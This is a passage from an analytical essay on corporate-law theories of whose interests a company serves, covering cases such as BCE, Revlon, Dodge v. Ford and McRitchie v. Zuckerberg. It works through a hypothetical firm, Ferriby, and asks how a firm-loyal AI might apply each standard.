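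Micheler's theory describes Ferriby well. The machinists' shared methods are a real part of what Ferriby is, and they would survive a complete change of shareholders. But facts about how an organisation works do not show which changes would be good for it. SAFE would break up the workshop's routines and create new ones for dealing with a supplier. Unless every organisation has an interest in staying as it is, Micheler's theory needs a further premise to support either plan.

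Watson, a company-law professor at the University of Auckland, accepts that the corporation is a fiction but argues that it has been separate from every human being since the seventeenth century. Her main example is the English East India Company. Until 1657, companies of its kind could run several separate funds of shareholders' money, but that year its charter required a permanent fund. She argues that boards then came to act in the interests of the shareholders' capital rather than those of the shareholders themselves.

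This identifies the entity with something definite, a fund that remains when its investors change. It also explains why a director might refuse shareholders who want to strip the company. At Ferriby, though, "the interests of the capital" still needs interpreting. GAMBLE raises the expected value of the shareholders' stake but has an even chance of wiping it out. A trustee charged with preserving the fund would refuse it, while one charged with growing the fund might accept.

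Directors who believe in shareholder primacy often justify long-term spending by appealing to "future shareholders". In the University of Auckland's *How companies can play the longer game* (2022), Watson asks why, if the company is its shareholders, directors should prefer people who have not yet bought shares to those who have. She would rather have directors say that they serve the company itself. That is more candid, but it is harder for an outsider to check than a claim about future shareholders, because an analyst can at least estimate what a plan will do to the share price in ten years.

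Her theory is directly relevant to AI because she thinks the corporation is already close to being an autonomous system. She suggests that human directors work under such tight constraints that replacing them with machines may be a less radical change than it seems. If she is right, the choice of the corporation's goal matters more. For the same reason, Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, expected corporate goal-setting to become the centre of the debate about AI and company law.

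### The good of the company in German law

German law has used the language of the entity view for decades. Section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act requires members of the management board to act with the care of a prudent manager. They do not breach this duty when making a business decision if they could reasonably assume that they were acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. German courts give them a margin of discretion. Wooldridge explains in *Duty of care and responsibilities of the management board* that the judges thought board members could not do their job without it.

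The Act does not define the company's good. A 2021 article by Mittwoch for the University of Oslo traces the modern idea to the industrialist Walther Rathenau, who argued that large companies mattered too much to the economy to be the private affair of their shareholders. His writings started a debate about the "company per se", an idea meant to make the company independent of the people who ran it and their individual interests. In 1937, under the Nazis, a new Stock Corporation Act required management boards to run companies as "the common benefit of the people and the state" demanded. The legislature removed these words in 1965 because of their Nazi connotations and because it thought them too obvious to need stating.

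Rathenau's followers detached the company from its shareholders, and the state then supplied its purpose, which should worry anyone who hopes that an entity separate from its investors will be safe from capture. German scholars have proposed various definitions since 1965, but Mittwoch finds that none has produced a binding standard of conduct. The nearest thing to an official statement is the foreword to Germany's non-binding governance code, which tells boards to consider shareholders, the workforce and other connected groups so as to secure the enterprise's continued existence and sustainable value creation. That sentence in effect combines the survival, value and composite readings, so a German Ferriby could cite it for either SAFE or KEEP THE PLANT.

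Section 93 is more useful on evidence than on goals. If it is disputed whether directors took proper care, they have to prove that they did. A firm-loyal AI could similarly refuse to treat a plan as good for Ferriby until the person proposing it had produced adequate information. This would not tell the AI what "good" meant, but it would make it harder for an executive to justify a plan merely by calling it good.

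### BCE and its bondholders

Canadian judges had to apply the entity view to one of the largest buyouts ever proposed. BCE, which owned the telephone company Bell Canada, put itself up for auction in 2007 after rumours of a bid. A group led by the Ontario teachers' pension fund won by offering $42.75 a share in Canadian dollars, about 40% above the earlier market price. The transaction came to about $52 billion. The buyers would borrow much of the money, and Bell Canada would guarantee about $30 billion of the debt.

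BCE's shareholders voted 97.93% in favour of the deal. Bell Canada's existing bonds had been safe investments, but the prospect of so much new debt cut their market value by about 20% on average. The bondholders, mostly large financial institutions, argued that the directors had treated them unfairly. An appeal court in Quebec blocked the deal because the board had not tried to restructure it to spare them.

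In *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada let the deal go ahead. The judges held that directors owe their fiduciary duty to the corporation and only to the corporation. They rejected any rule that one set of interests, such as the shareholders', should always prevail over another. Directors may look at the interests of shareholders, employees, creditors, consumers, governments and the environment to inform their decisions, and must treat those affected fairly, "commensurate with the corporation's duties as a responsible corporate citizen". The board had considered the bondholders and had promised to honour their contracts. All three bids would have added heavy debt, and the bondholders could have negotiated protection when they bought. (What directors owe creditors when a company is close to failing is a separate problem.)

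The court stated the entity view very firmly but was much less firm about why the buyout was good for the entity. It said that the corporation's interests "arguably favoured" the offer because a buyout had become inevitable, Bell Canada needed to change, and private ownership would free it from the pressure of short-term public reporting. It then asked only whether the directors' choice fell within a range of reasonable ones. A reader who cared mainly about the corporation's survival could have looked at the $30 billion and reached the opposite conclusion.

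That worry proved practical. The deal required a certificate that BCE would still be solvent afterwards, and the accounting firm KPMG would not give one in the markets of late 2008. York University's *BCE Inc v 1976 Debentureholders* (2008) dates the buyers' withdrawal to December 11, eight days before the court published its reasons. This does not prove that the directors were wrong in June 2007, before the financial crisis. But although a board, three courts and several sets of advisers had discussed the company's interest, a narrower check that an outside accountant could apply stopped the deal.

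In 2019 the Canadian Parliament wrote part of the court's approach into statute by amending the *Canada Business Corporations Act* (1985). Under the amended Act, directors acting in the best interests of the corporation "may consider" the interests of shareholders, employees, retirees and pensioners, creditors, consumers and governments, as well as the environment and "the long-term interests of the corporation". The list is not exhaustive or weighted, and directors need not consider any item on it. The last item is also circular, because directors would be working out what is best for the corporation by considering what is best for it in the long term. According to Waitzer, the committee that recommended the original wording deliberately did not explain what "the best interests of the corporation" meant.

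A Canadian Ferriby could therefore defend SAFE by citing its value and KEEP THE PLANT by citing its employees. GAMBLE would be harder to justify because of its effect on creditors, but the statute doesn't expressly rule it out. An AI that followed the Canadian formula would know whose interests it could consider but would still need someone to choose between them.

### A company worth more dissolved than alive

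The readings come apart most sharply when a company has a good reason to stop. Suppose that Ferriby's customers are slowly changing to a kind of pump it can't make, and that a developer offers a high price for its land. Ferriby is solvent and could carry on for years at a modest profit. Or it could sell everything, pay its debts and dissolve. In units of $100,000, as before:

| | Carry on | Dissolve |
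|---|---|---|
| Creditors | 60 | 60 |
| Shareholders | 20 | 50 |
| **Firm value** | 80 | **110** |
| Employee rents | 25 | 0 |
| **Team total** | 105 | **110** |

The survival reading requires Ferriby to carry on, however high the developer's offer. That answer is definite but hard to defend. Refusing would cost the shareholders 30 to preserve 25 for the employees, while a sale could pay the employees their 25 in full and leave the shareholders 5 better off. Compared with such a sale, refusing would benefit only the executives, who would keep their jobs, and perhaps Ferriby itself, though nobody has shown that anything can be a gain for Ferriby in the sense that would justify the cost.

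On the firm-value reading, Ferriby should dissolve, because dissolution yields 110 rather than 80. That answer is sensible, but Ferriby won't exist after the sale, so it can't be made richer. The extra 30 goes only to the shareholders, and it can count as a reason to dissolve only if the board cares about them. While a company is running, its wealth is easy to confuse with the wealth of the people who have claims on it, but at dissolution "firm value" plainly means value to lenders and shareholders.

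The composite reading also favors dissolving if every dollar counts equally, but only by 5. The answer would change if Calder's office reported the employees' rents as 31 instead of 25, or if an adviser gave those rents a quarter more weight than other money.

Keay's model has particular difficulty here because maximising wealth favours the sale, while ensuring the company's survival rules it out. His 2008 article assumes a solvent company and leaves insolvency for different treatment, which doesn't help because Ferriby is solvent. Keay could put wealth first and treat survival as a warning against reckless risks. This would give the right answer, but the company would no longer be an end in itself. The Canadian court avoided the problem by emphasising the long-term interests of a corporation that is "an ongoing concern", which leaves open how a board should decide whether it ought to remain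 one.

The law also fits badly with the idea that a corporation has an interest in its own survival. In Delaware, the board can propose dissolving a healthy company, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can approve it. In Germany, the shareholders can normally dissolve one with a three-quarters majority. Neither system requires them to show that dissolution would benefit the company.

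### Who speaks for the entity

The practical objection to the entity view is that a corporation can't speak for itself, so someone has to speak for it. The obvious candidates are its managers, whom the duty to the corporation is supposed to control. If Calder says that Ferriby needs a larger plant or a new headquarters, Ferriby can't contradict her. Shareholders can at least vote and sell their shares, and employees can complain or leave. William Allen, a former head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote that to law-and-economics scholars the idea of the company as a social entity was "barely coherent and dangerously wrong". The danger they saw was largely that managers would answer to nobody.

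On the entity view, the corporation is separate from everyone, so no insider can claim to be the corporation. At Dole, David Murdock's deputy acted as though Murdock's wishes were the company's, but on this view Murdock's large shareholding gave him no authority to speak as the company. The same is true of Calder as chief executive, of a founder who built the business, and of a majority of the shareholders acting for themselves. Shareholder primacy gives a weaker answer to a controlling shareholder, who can claim with some truth that the company should be run mostly for their benefit.

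An AI could apply this idea by asking whether the reason for a plan would still hold if someone else had Calder's job and her shares. Buying the worthless machine fails this test, because the only reason to buy it was that Calder was selling it. Keeping the workshop because she likes running a large one also fails, as does choosing GAMBLE because it makes her own shares worth more. The AI could use the test against any insider without needing a theory of what is good for companies.

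It stops working once Calder learns to give reasons that don't mention herself. She can say that skilled staff are Ferriby's strength, or that a company must take risks to grow, and either reason would apply equally if a stranger ran the business. To judge between them, the AI needs a measure of Ferriby's good that she did not choose. Of the three readings, only firm value distinguishes SAFE from KEEP THE PLANT without a further choice of weights and also lets a company close when it should. But firm value is the sum of what lenders and shareholders hold, so an AI that used it would be serving them in the company's name.

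## Shareholder primacy: the arguments and the law

If a company's good is ultimately money for people, supporters of shareholder primacy prefer to specify which people, and they equate the corporate interest with the interest of the shareholders. On this view, a board may treat its machinists, lenders and neighbours generously only if its reason is that the shareholders will gain. Ferriby's board would rank the three plans by equity value, which puts GAMBLE first with 60, SAFE second with 40 and KEEP THE PLANT last with 35.

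People who defend shareholder primacy may be making any of three claims. The legal claim, which can be tested against statutes and judgments, is that directors must put shareholders first. The moral claim is that shareholders are entitled to be put first. The economic claim is that society ends up richer if directors run companies for shareholders. Someone can accept one of these and reject the other two. In *A Critique of the American Law Institute's Draft Restatement of the Corporate Objective*, Bainbridge (2022) argues that Delaware law forbids directors to benefit other groups at shareholders' expense, but takes no side on whether it should.

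### The executive as an employee

The best-known moral argument comes from the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, reasoned in four steps:

1. A corporate executive is an employee of the people who own the business.
2. An employee should run the business as the owners wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom.
3. An executive who gives up profit for a social goal is spending other people's money, which amounts to taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds.
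4. Taxing and spending are the work of governments, which the public can choose and check.

The first step is weak as a matter of law. Ferriby, not its shareholders, owns the workshop and employs Calder, and the shareholders can't give her orders. Friedman's defenders can replace the claim of ownership with the claim that investors hand over their money on the understanding that directors will use it to make them more. The argument then rests on a promise, and a typical company charter contains very few promises. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite DowDuPont's charter, which allowed it to engage in "any lawful act or activity", and add that corporation statutes have never required companies to pursue profit. An understanding need not be written in a charter, and most people who buy shares do hope to make money. But machinists who spent years learning Ferriby's designs may also have had an unwritten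 understanding.

That affects the third step. Friedman recognised that stockholders, customers or employees might pay for an executive's good works, through lower returns, higher prices or lower wages. Nobody can call a decision a tax without knowing whose money it was beforehand. The machinists get 25 in rents under KEEP THE PLANT and 10 under SAFE. If a settled understanding made the difference of 15 theirs, moving the work taxes them; otherwise, keeping the plant taxes the shareholders. Friedman assumed, without arguing for it, that the money belonged to the shareholders.

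Critics of the fourth step reply that governments often fail to act on urgent problems. Friedman expected this objection and answered that people who make it have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically. His answer is fair against an executive who is pursuing a cause, but weaker against one who merely refuses to betray employees' trust.

The second step gives insiders more discretion than Friedman's reputation suggests. He accepted that a company might pay for amenities in a town where it is the main employer, because this could attract workers, lower the wage bill or reduce theft. He did not object to such spending, only to calling it social responsibility, which he thought was "hypocritical window dressing." Calder could justify keeping her large plant on the same grounds, though an outsider could at least ask her to show that it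 is profitable. Friedman conceded that judging an executive's performance is not easy, though he thought the criterion was straightforward.

### Whoever gets what is left

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, American scholars of law and economics, made the main economic argument for shareholder primacy in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). Contracts fix what lenders, suppliers and employees are owed. Shareholders receive what remains, so they gain when the business improves and lose when it makes mistakes. Shareholders therefore have the strongest reason to want good decisions, while everyone else can bargain for protection in advance.

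For example, Ferriby's creditors receive their 60 under both SAFE and KEEP THE PLANT, so the shareholders get the whole difference in firm value, 100 against 95. If every other claim were as fixed and safe as the creditors', a board could compare only the shareholders' payoffs and still choose the plan with the highest total value.

The machinists' claim is not fixed, since they lose 15. Easterbrook and Fischel would answer that the machinists should have asked for severance pay. Suppose they had, and Ferriby owed them 15 if it moved the work. SAFE would then leave the shareholders 25 instead of 40, and a board that cared only about them would keep the plant, which is worth 35 to them. Any severance bill above 5 would be enough to change the board's choice. On this argument, a better contract would protect the machinists more effectively than a share of the directors' loyalty.

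The main dispute is whether people can write such contracts. As Blair and Stout note, Easterbrook and Fischel accept that employees and others make firm-specific investments, but defend shareholder primacy by arguing that contracts protect these people adequately. Blair and Stout think contracts often can't do so when joint work is long and complicated, for reasons that are part of their team-production theory.

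Critics also dispute the premise that only shareholders bear the residual risk. The American Law Institute mostly sides with shareholders, but a comment in its *Restatement of the Law, Corporate Governance* (2022) observes that employees depend on a company's survival even more than stockholders do, because they "cannot diversify away the risk of firm failure". Unlike an investor, who can own shares in a hundred companies, a Ferriby machinist has one job and skills that are worth much less anywhere else.

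GAMBLE exposes a further gap in the residual-claimant argument, because it favours the shareholders only by leaving the creditors to bear the loss if the pump fails. (What a board owes creditors in that position comes later.) Shareholders gain from every improvement in the company, but when it has debts they can also gain from a change that leaves it worse off. The argument is therefore sound where other people's claims are fixed and safe, but unreliable elsewhere, including under GAMBLE, where the claims are neither fixed nor safe.

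### Agency costs

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling began from a manager's temptation to spend the company's money on herself. Suppose Ferriby could buy something that costs *c* and is worth *b* to Calder. If she owns a fraction *α* of the shares, the purchase costs her only *αc*, so she will want it whenever *b* is greater than *αc*. If she owns the whole company, *α* is 1 and she buys only what is worth its price to her. If she owns a tenth of the shares and values a $100,000 refit of her office at $15,000, she gains $5,000 from it, because her shares lose only $10,000. The other shareholders lose $90,000.

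Investors who foresee this pay less for the shares, so a founder who wants to sell some has a reason to accept outside checks. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what investors spend on monitoring the manager, what the manager spends on giving them assurances, and the loss that remains after both. Many lawyers and economists concluded that the main task of company law was to reduce these costs by getting managers to act in shareholders' interests.

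Blair and Stout disputed that conclusion. They pointed out that partnerships and family firms also employ managers who may cheat, so the problem explains little about what is special in a public corporation. They also argued that if directors were the shareholders' agents, it would be strange for the law to give shareholders so little control over them.

A simpler difficulty is that lenders and machinists also have an agency problem with Calder, because her office refit leaves less money to repay the bank and keep the workshop going. Jensen and Meckling knew this, and gave a good part of their article to the conflict between shareholders and lenders. Their model explains very well why somebody must watch the manager, but it does not show that the manager should work for the shareholders alone.

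### A manager with two masters

Another of Easterbrook and Fischel's arguments does not depend on what shareholders deserve. They wrote that a manager told to serve both shareholders and the community is "freed of both and is answerable to neither". In an essay on the corporate objective, first published in 2001, Jensen made the same case for a single goal. Both arguments develop Berle's reply to Dodd.

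The reasoning is that a manager with conflicting goals can excuse almost any result by pointing to whichever goal it happened to serve. With a single measure, the manager loses that excuse and outsiders have something to check. If Calder wants to keep the plant over SAFE and shareholders are the only beneficiaries, she has to claim that the machinists' skill and loyalty are worth at least 5 more to the shareholders than the present figures show, and somebody can ask her where the money will come from.

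This argument matters most for a firm-loyal AI. Its first half is convincing, but the second half, that the single measure should be shareholder wealth, needs more support than it gets. Jensen himself wanted managers to maximise the long-run value of all the financial claims on the firm, including debt, rather than the value of equity alone. At Ferriby, that means choosing SAFE over GAMBLE.

The check is also weaker in practice than in theory because, as Lipton observed, courts rarely make it. Blair and Stout say directors do not breach the duty of loyalty by building a lavish headquarters or giving the company's money to their favourite charities, so a lawsuit over Calder's new office would probably fail. An AI that saw every purchase order could apply the standard far more often than any judge does, so rare enforcement is a weaker objection to the standard for an AI than for a board.

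### Ford and the Dodge brothers

The legal claim usually begins with the Dodge brothers' lawsuit against the Ford Motor Company. Henry Ford owned 58% of the company, and John and Horace Dodge, who were making cars of their own by the time they sued, owned 10%. Between 1911 and 1915 the company paid $41 million in special dividends on top of its regular ones. In 1916 Ford announced that the special dividends would stop. He planned to put the money into a huge new plant at River Rouge, cut the price of his cars and employ more people, and he said openly that he wanted to share the benefits of the business more widely.

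The most quoted sentence on the subject comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), which says that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". The court's order was more modest. According to the Eastern District of Michigan in *Kales v. Woodworth* (1927), it required the company to distribute half of its cash surplus because the refusal to pay had been arbitrary. But the judges would not stop the new plant because, they said, judges are not business experts. Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence a gratuitous remark.

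Blair and Stout read the case as a dispute between shareholders. Ford Motor was closely held, with only a few owners, several of whom had also helped run it. In such companies a majority can deny dividends to a minority, and shareholders owe one another special legal duties. The Dodges wanted cash to compete with Henry Ford, which gave him a strong reason to withhold it. His talk of workers and customers may have been, in Blair and Stout's phrase, "a provocative red herring".

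This reading fits the facts, but the judges described what directors of a business corporation are for, without suggesting that they were applying a special rule for small groups of owners. The sentence seems to be good evidence of what judges in 1919 believed, though it gives little reason to expect that a court would order the board of a widely held company to pay.

Ford might have won with a different defence. Roe (2021) points out that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a great deal of cash for River Rouge, so he had an ordinary business reason to keep the money. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois court showed how broadly a court can interpret such reasons. Philip Wrigley refused to install lights at the Chicago Cubs' stadium, although night games would probably have sold more tickets, and a shareholder alleged that he was putting the neighbourhood ahead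 of profit. The court dismissed the claim. It suggested a better argument than Wrigley is said to have offered, that a decline in the neighbourhood might hurt the team in the long run.

### When the company is for sale

Shareholder primacy is clearest in Delaware when a board sells the company. In 1985 Pantry Pride, which the financier Ronald Perelman controlled, made a hostile bid for the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon's directors preferred a friendly buyer, the investment firm Forstmann Little, and gave it an option to buy two divisions cheaply. The option would have made Revlon much less attractive to other bidders. In return Forstmann promised, among other things, to support the price of notes that Revlon had issued to some of its investors.

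In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that once the break-up of the company had become inevitable, the directors' role changed from defending it to acting as "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". The directors had ended the auction early to protect noteholders. The court rejected this justification because the noteholders had a contract, while the shareholders were about to lose their stake for good.

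The year before, in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, the same court had let directors resisting a takeover consider its effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the community. Blair and Stout took *Unocal* as a rejection of shareholder primacy. They explain *Revlon* as an exception for companies about to pass to a controlling owner, whose directors will no longer be independent enough to balance different groups' interests. But the *Revlon* judges also limited *Unocal*, saying that a board may consider other groups only if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". Later decisions also tend to support shareholder primacy. Bainbridge quotes Laster, the judge in the Dole case, who held in the *Trados* litigation (2013) that directors must try to maximise the corporation's value "for the benefit of its residual claimants", not for those with contractual claims.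 On Delaware law, Bainbridge's argument is stronger than Blair and Stout's.

The rule would make a difference at Ferriby. Suppose the board has decided to sell, and one bidder's offer values the company at 100, while another's values it at 95. The first bidder plans to move the work to a supplier, and the second would keep the workshop. After the creditors are paid their 60, the shareholders would get 40 from the first offer and 35 from the second, so the board has to take the first. In this case neither Calder's forecasts nor her idea of the long run matters much, because an outsider has put a price on the company and will pay it.

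### Craigslist's founders and eBay

A Delaware court applied similar reasoning to craigslist, the classified advertising website, although no sale of the company was under way. Craigslist had three shareholders. Its managers, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, together held a large majority, and the online auction company eBay held 28.4%. Craigslist charged for very few of its listings because Newmark and Buckmaster saw it as a service to local communities. After eBay launched a competing site in the United States, the two men used their control of the board to weaken eBay's position. One measure, known as a poison pill, would have made it hard for eBay to sell its shares as a block. Another offered new shares to any shareholder who gave craigslist the first chance to buy its stock. eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9%.

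William Chandler, the judge in *eBay Domestic Holdings v. Newmark* (2010), cancelled both measures. Newmark and Buckmaster said the pill would protect craigslist's public-spirited culture after their deaths. Chandler answered that they had chosen a for-profit corporation, whose directors must "promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders". He upheld a third measure, a staggered board that kept eBay from electing a director.

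Supporters of shareholder primacy often cite the judgment as proof that the duty is real. It does show that a board can't defend itself by saying it has no interest in making money for shareholders. But Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for its listings, and he saw nothing wrong in principle with a company offering a mostly free service. As in the Ford case, the company was closely held and a minority shareholder was complaining about the majority. Blair and Stout wrote eleven years before the judgment, but their reading of the Ford case fits it nearly as well.

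Ford, Newmark and Buckmaster were also unusually frank in court, where each said he was putting something ahead of shareholders' profit. An executive who gave a long-run business reason for the same conduct would have been much harder to sue successfully, and Calder is unlikely to make the same admission.

### Section 172 and who can enforce it

Section 172 of Britain's Companies Act is a softened form of shareholder primacy. It requires directors to consider employees and others, but only as part of promoting the company's success for its members. If Ferriby were British, a director who favoured KEEP THE PLANT would need to believe in good faith that it was best for the shareholders, and could not simply add the machinists' 25 to the total.

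The enforcement rules also favour members. Directors owe the duty to the company, and if the board won't sue, the 2006 Act lets only members ask a court for permission to sue in the company's name. Employees are on the list of people whom directors must consider, but they have no claim if directors fail to consider them. Regulations made in 2018 required large companies to publish an annual statement on how their directors had regard to the listed matters. Employees can read and quote this statement, though the company writes it. The section also provides that if a company's purposes include something other than its members' benefit, its directors must pursue those purposes instead.

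### The American Law Institute's text

The American Law Institute gives two versions of the corporate objective because state laws differ. In what it calls common-law jurisdictions, such as Delaware, a corporation should enhance its economic value for the benefit of its shareholders, and in doing so may consider employees, business partners, the community, the environment and ethics. In "stakeholder" jurisdictions, the beneficiaries may be shareholders "and/or" other groups, as far as state law permits. More than half the states have stakeholder statutes, which legislatures passed largely in reaction to takeovers and to *Revlon*. Some of these statutes keep shareholders first, some list them among other interests without a ranking, and a few expressly provide that no group need have priority. Under both versions, a corporation may also give reasonable sums to charity, whether or not the gifts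 add to its value.

The Institute's examples are more informative than its definition. In one, a company has a cash offer of $2.9 billion from a buyer who will move much of the manufacturing to cheaper suppliers, and another of $2.7 billion from a buyer who will leave the factories alone. A Delaware board that blocks the higher offer departs from the objective, but a board in a stakeholder state is allowed to block it.

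In another example, a company that is not for sale must choose where to build a factory. Building near its present workforce would raise profits by 5% a year for five years, while building in a poorer country would raise them by 15%. The Institute concludes that even in Delaware either choice may be consistent with the objective, provided the board properly judges it to be in the long-term interests of the corporation and its shareholders. A third pair of examples concerns a lender that earns about $100 million a year. It may forgo about $3 million annually on risky inner-city loans if its managers believe that healthy cities will eventually help its business, but it may not forgo $24 million if they can name no benefit to shareholders.

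A Delaware Ferriby could therefore choose KEEP THE PLANT by finding that a skilled workforce will pay off eventually. If it decided the next day to sell the company, it could be obliged to accept the bid from the buyer who will dismantle the plant. Shareholders come first in both cases, but their priority settles the decision only once the company is for sale.

Bainbridge objects that the text leaves unclear whether directors may make shareholders a little worse off to make others much better off. He wants the text to forbid this in every state, because he reads the stakeholder statutes as tie-breakers that apply only when shareholders lose nothing. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Institute's view that most of the statutes were meant to permit the $2.7 billion sale. He also thinks it is a mistake to give a corporation an objective, since only people have objectives. He would instead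 put the rule among the duties of directors and managers. The section by itself imposes no obligations on anyone.

The text is current but not final. Since approving it, the Institute's members have voted only on other parts of the project. In their most recent vote, in May 2026, they approved further sections on corporate structure, care and loyalty and sent one back for revision, according to the American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026). Lawyers and judges may cite an approved draft as the Institute's position until it publishes the official version, according to the project page for the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Corporate Governance*.

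### The end of history, and afterwards

In *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that there was "no longer any serious competitor" to the view that company law should mainly seek to increase long-term shareholder value. They said three rival models had failed: the American company of the 1950s and 1960s, whose managers saw themselves as public stewards; the German company with workers on its board; and the French or Japanese company guided by the state. They expected competition and the growing number of shareholders to bring opinion into line with the shareholder view first, and the law to follow.

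Opinion later shifted away from shareholder primacy. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, dropped its support for the doctrine and said that companies should serve customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders. The British Academy and the World Economic Forum issued similar statements within months. Also in 2019, France amended its Civil Code to require companies to take social and environmental issues into account, and Canada passed the amendment described earlier. By 2022, 34 American states offered the benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of others.

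It is doubtful that much of this changed what companies do. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon judge the new promises "largely vague and aspirational", and note that few companies have put them in their charters, where they might have legal force. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, two critics of the movement, contacted companies whose chief executives had signed the Roundtable's statement and asked who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that replied, one said that its board had. The other chief executives either redefined the corporate interest without asking their directors or did not mean what they signed, in which case the statement changed nothing.

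Delaware's courts became more explicit about shareholder primacy after 2001, in the craigslist and *Trados* decisions. Hansmann and Kraakman were wrong that the argument was over, and wrong about Germany, which still has workers on its boards. They were closer to right about the law in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.

### What the view settles

Of the five questions that a usable target has to answer, shareholder primacy answers the first outright. Shareholders count, and everyone else matters only through what they do for shareholders. It also goes a long way towards answering the second. The machinists' rents get no weight of their own, and each share of the same class counts equally, so Calder's 100,000 shares get a tenth of the weight because they are a tenth of the total. The American Law Institute treats this as part of the "deep structure" of company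 law. Directors who own shares may vote for a dividend without a conflict of interest, because every shareholder gains in proportion. (Shareholders who want different things are a separate difficulty.)

Shareholder primacy leaves the other three questions open. Friedman, the Delaware judges and the British statute all allow for the long run, but none specifies how long that is. The figures still come from the company's officers, unless a bidder makes a cash offer. Disputes go to the board, whose answer a court will normally accept. An AI told to serve Ferriby's shareholders would know that the machinists' 15 is not in itself a reason to reject SAFE, but it would still have to ask Calder's office how likely the new pump is to work.

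## Which shareholders, over what period, measured how

Under shareholder primacy, an AI serves a group whose members can disagree. If Ferriby's shareholders do, someone has to decide which of them count as "the shareholders", and Calder would probably offer to make that decision.

The problem need not arise if markets work well enough, according to a result economists call Fisher separation, after Irving Fisher. In such markets, all shareholders want their company to maximise its market value, whatever their own tastes and needs.

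### When all shareholders want the same plan

Suppose Ferriby can pay its shareholders $4 million today or $5.5 million in a year, and everybody can borrow and lend at 10%. Ana and Ben each own a tenth of the shares. Ana wants to spend money now. If Ferriby waits, she can borrow $500,000 today and repay the loan with the $550,000 she receives next year, whereas an early payment would give her only $400,000. Ben is saving. If Ferriby waits, he will have $550,000 in a year, whereas if it paid early, he could lend out his $400,000 and end the year with only $440,000. Both of them want Ferriby to wait, and the board can work this out without knowing anything about either, because at 10% the later payment is worth $5 million today.

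Now suppose Ana's bank charges her 40%. It will lend her about $393,000 against the $550,000 she would get next year, so she would rather have $400,000 from Ferriby now. The company's prospects haven't changed, but its shareholders now disagree.

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes the conditions under which the argument for maximizing market value holds. Markets must be complete, meaning people can trade any future payment, including one that depends on an uncertain event, at a price common to everyone. Shareholders can then rearrange their money across time and risk for themselves. Each company must also be a perfect competitor, too small to affect the prices at which it buys and sells, so that its decisions don't change what its shareholders pay for goods or earn at work.

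Hart and Zingales give the example of a General Motors shareholder who buys cars and may want low prices even if they reduce profit. Another who works for the company may want high wages. Suppose that only Ferriby makes a certain pump, and that raising its price would add $500,000 to profits. An investor and a water utility that each own 5% of the shares would each gain $25,000, but the utility would pay $60,000 more for its pumps, so it wants the old price. If other companies sold an identical pump, Ferriby couldn't raise the price, and the two shareholders would have no reason to disagree.

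Risk can divide shareholders too. Someone with 10,000 Ferriby shares would have $40,000 for certain under SAFE, and either $120,000 or nothing under GAMBLE. If she could sell her shares for their expected value of $60,000 before anyone tested the new pump, she would have no reason to object to GAMBLE. If she couldn't find a buyer and the shares were her life savings, she might well prefer SAFE.

No real market meets these conditions exactly. But if a large company's shares trade every day, a shareholder who needs cash can sell a few, so the board can usually ignore differences in how soon shareholders want their money. Selling shares does not settle disagreements that come from what else shareholders own or what they care about besides money.

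### Owners with other holdings

Most of Meta's outside shareholders have many other investments, so their returns depend mainly on how the whole market does. In June 2023, institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and the law requires many of them to diversify.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, alleged in a lawsuit that Meta had raised its own value by pursuing users' attention at the expense of teenagers' mental health and public debate, and that this damaged the economy and therefore its shareholders' other investments. Mark Zuckerberg and the other directors had a much larger share of their wealth in Meta than a typical investor did. McRitchie argued that this gave them a conflict of interest, so they should have to prove that their decisions were fair.

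Laster (2024), who had also decided the Dole case, dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company alone. No Delaware court had said so explicitly, so he inferred the rule from older decisions. For example, Revlon's board had exchanged notes for 10 million of its shareholders' shares shortly before the company's sale. Many noteholders were therefore probably still shareholders, yet the Delaware Supreme Court gave no weight to what they stood to lose on the notes. If directors may not consider their shareholders' other investments in the same company, they can hardly have a duty to consider investments in other companies.

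Laster accepted that companies can profit by imposing costs on other people, but thought regulation was the better remedy. He also drew on work by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that what is good for a portfolio can be bad for the public. Suppose a fund owns a tenth of Ferriby and a tenth of its only rival. A price cut would earn Ferriby $800,000, cost the rival $1.2 million and save their customers $1 million. Together, the companies and their customers would be $600,000 better off. The fund would gain $80,000 on its Ferriby shares but lose $120,000 on its shares in the rival, so an AI that served the fund's portfolio would advise Ferriby against the price cut. Hart and Zingales warn that managers who maximised the combined value of several companies could exploit a monopoly without making an agreement that competition authorities could find.

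There is also a practical objection. Laster cites Richard Booth, another law professor, who observed that investors hold different portfolios with different goals, so managers would have to decide whose to favour. An AI can read Ferriby's accounts, but it can't know what else three hundred investors own, and Calder could describe whatever typical portfolio best suited her plan. The single-company rule is easier to apply and harder to abuse. Its drawback is that harm to outsiders counts only if it eventually harms the company.

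Laster said this cost has limits because a company that becomes a pariah will not prosper. A company that prefers McRitchie's approach can adopt it in its charter, and Laster drafted sample clauses. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) called the result unsurprising but objected that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on what boards may choose to do.

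### Preferred and common shares at Trados

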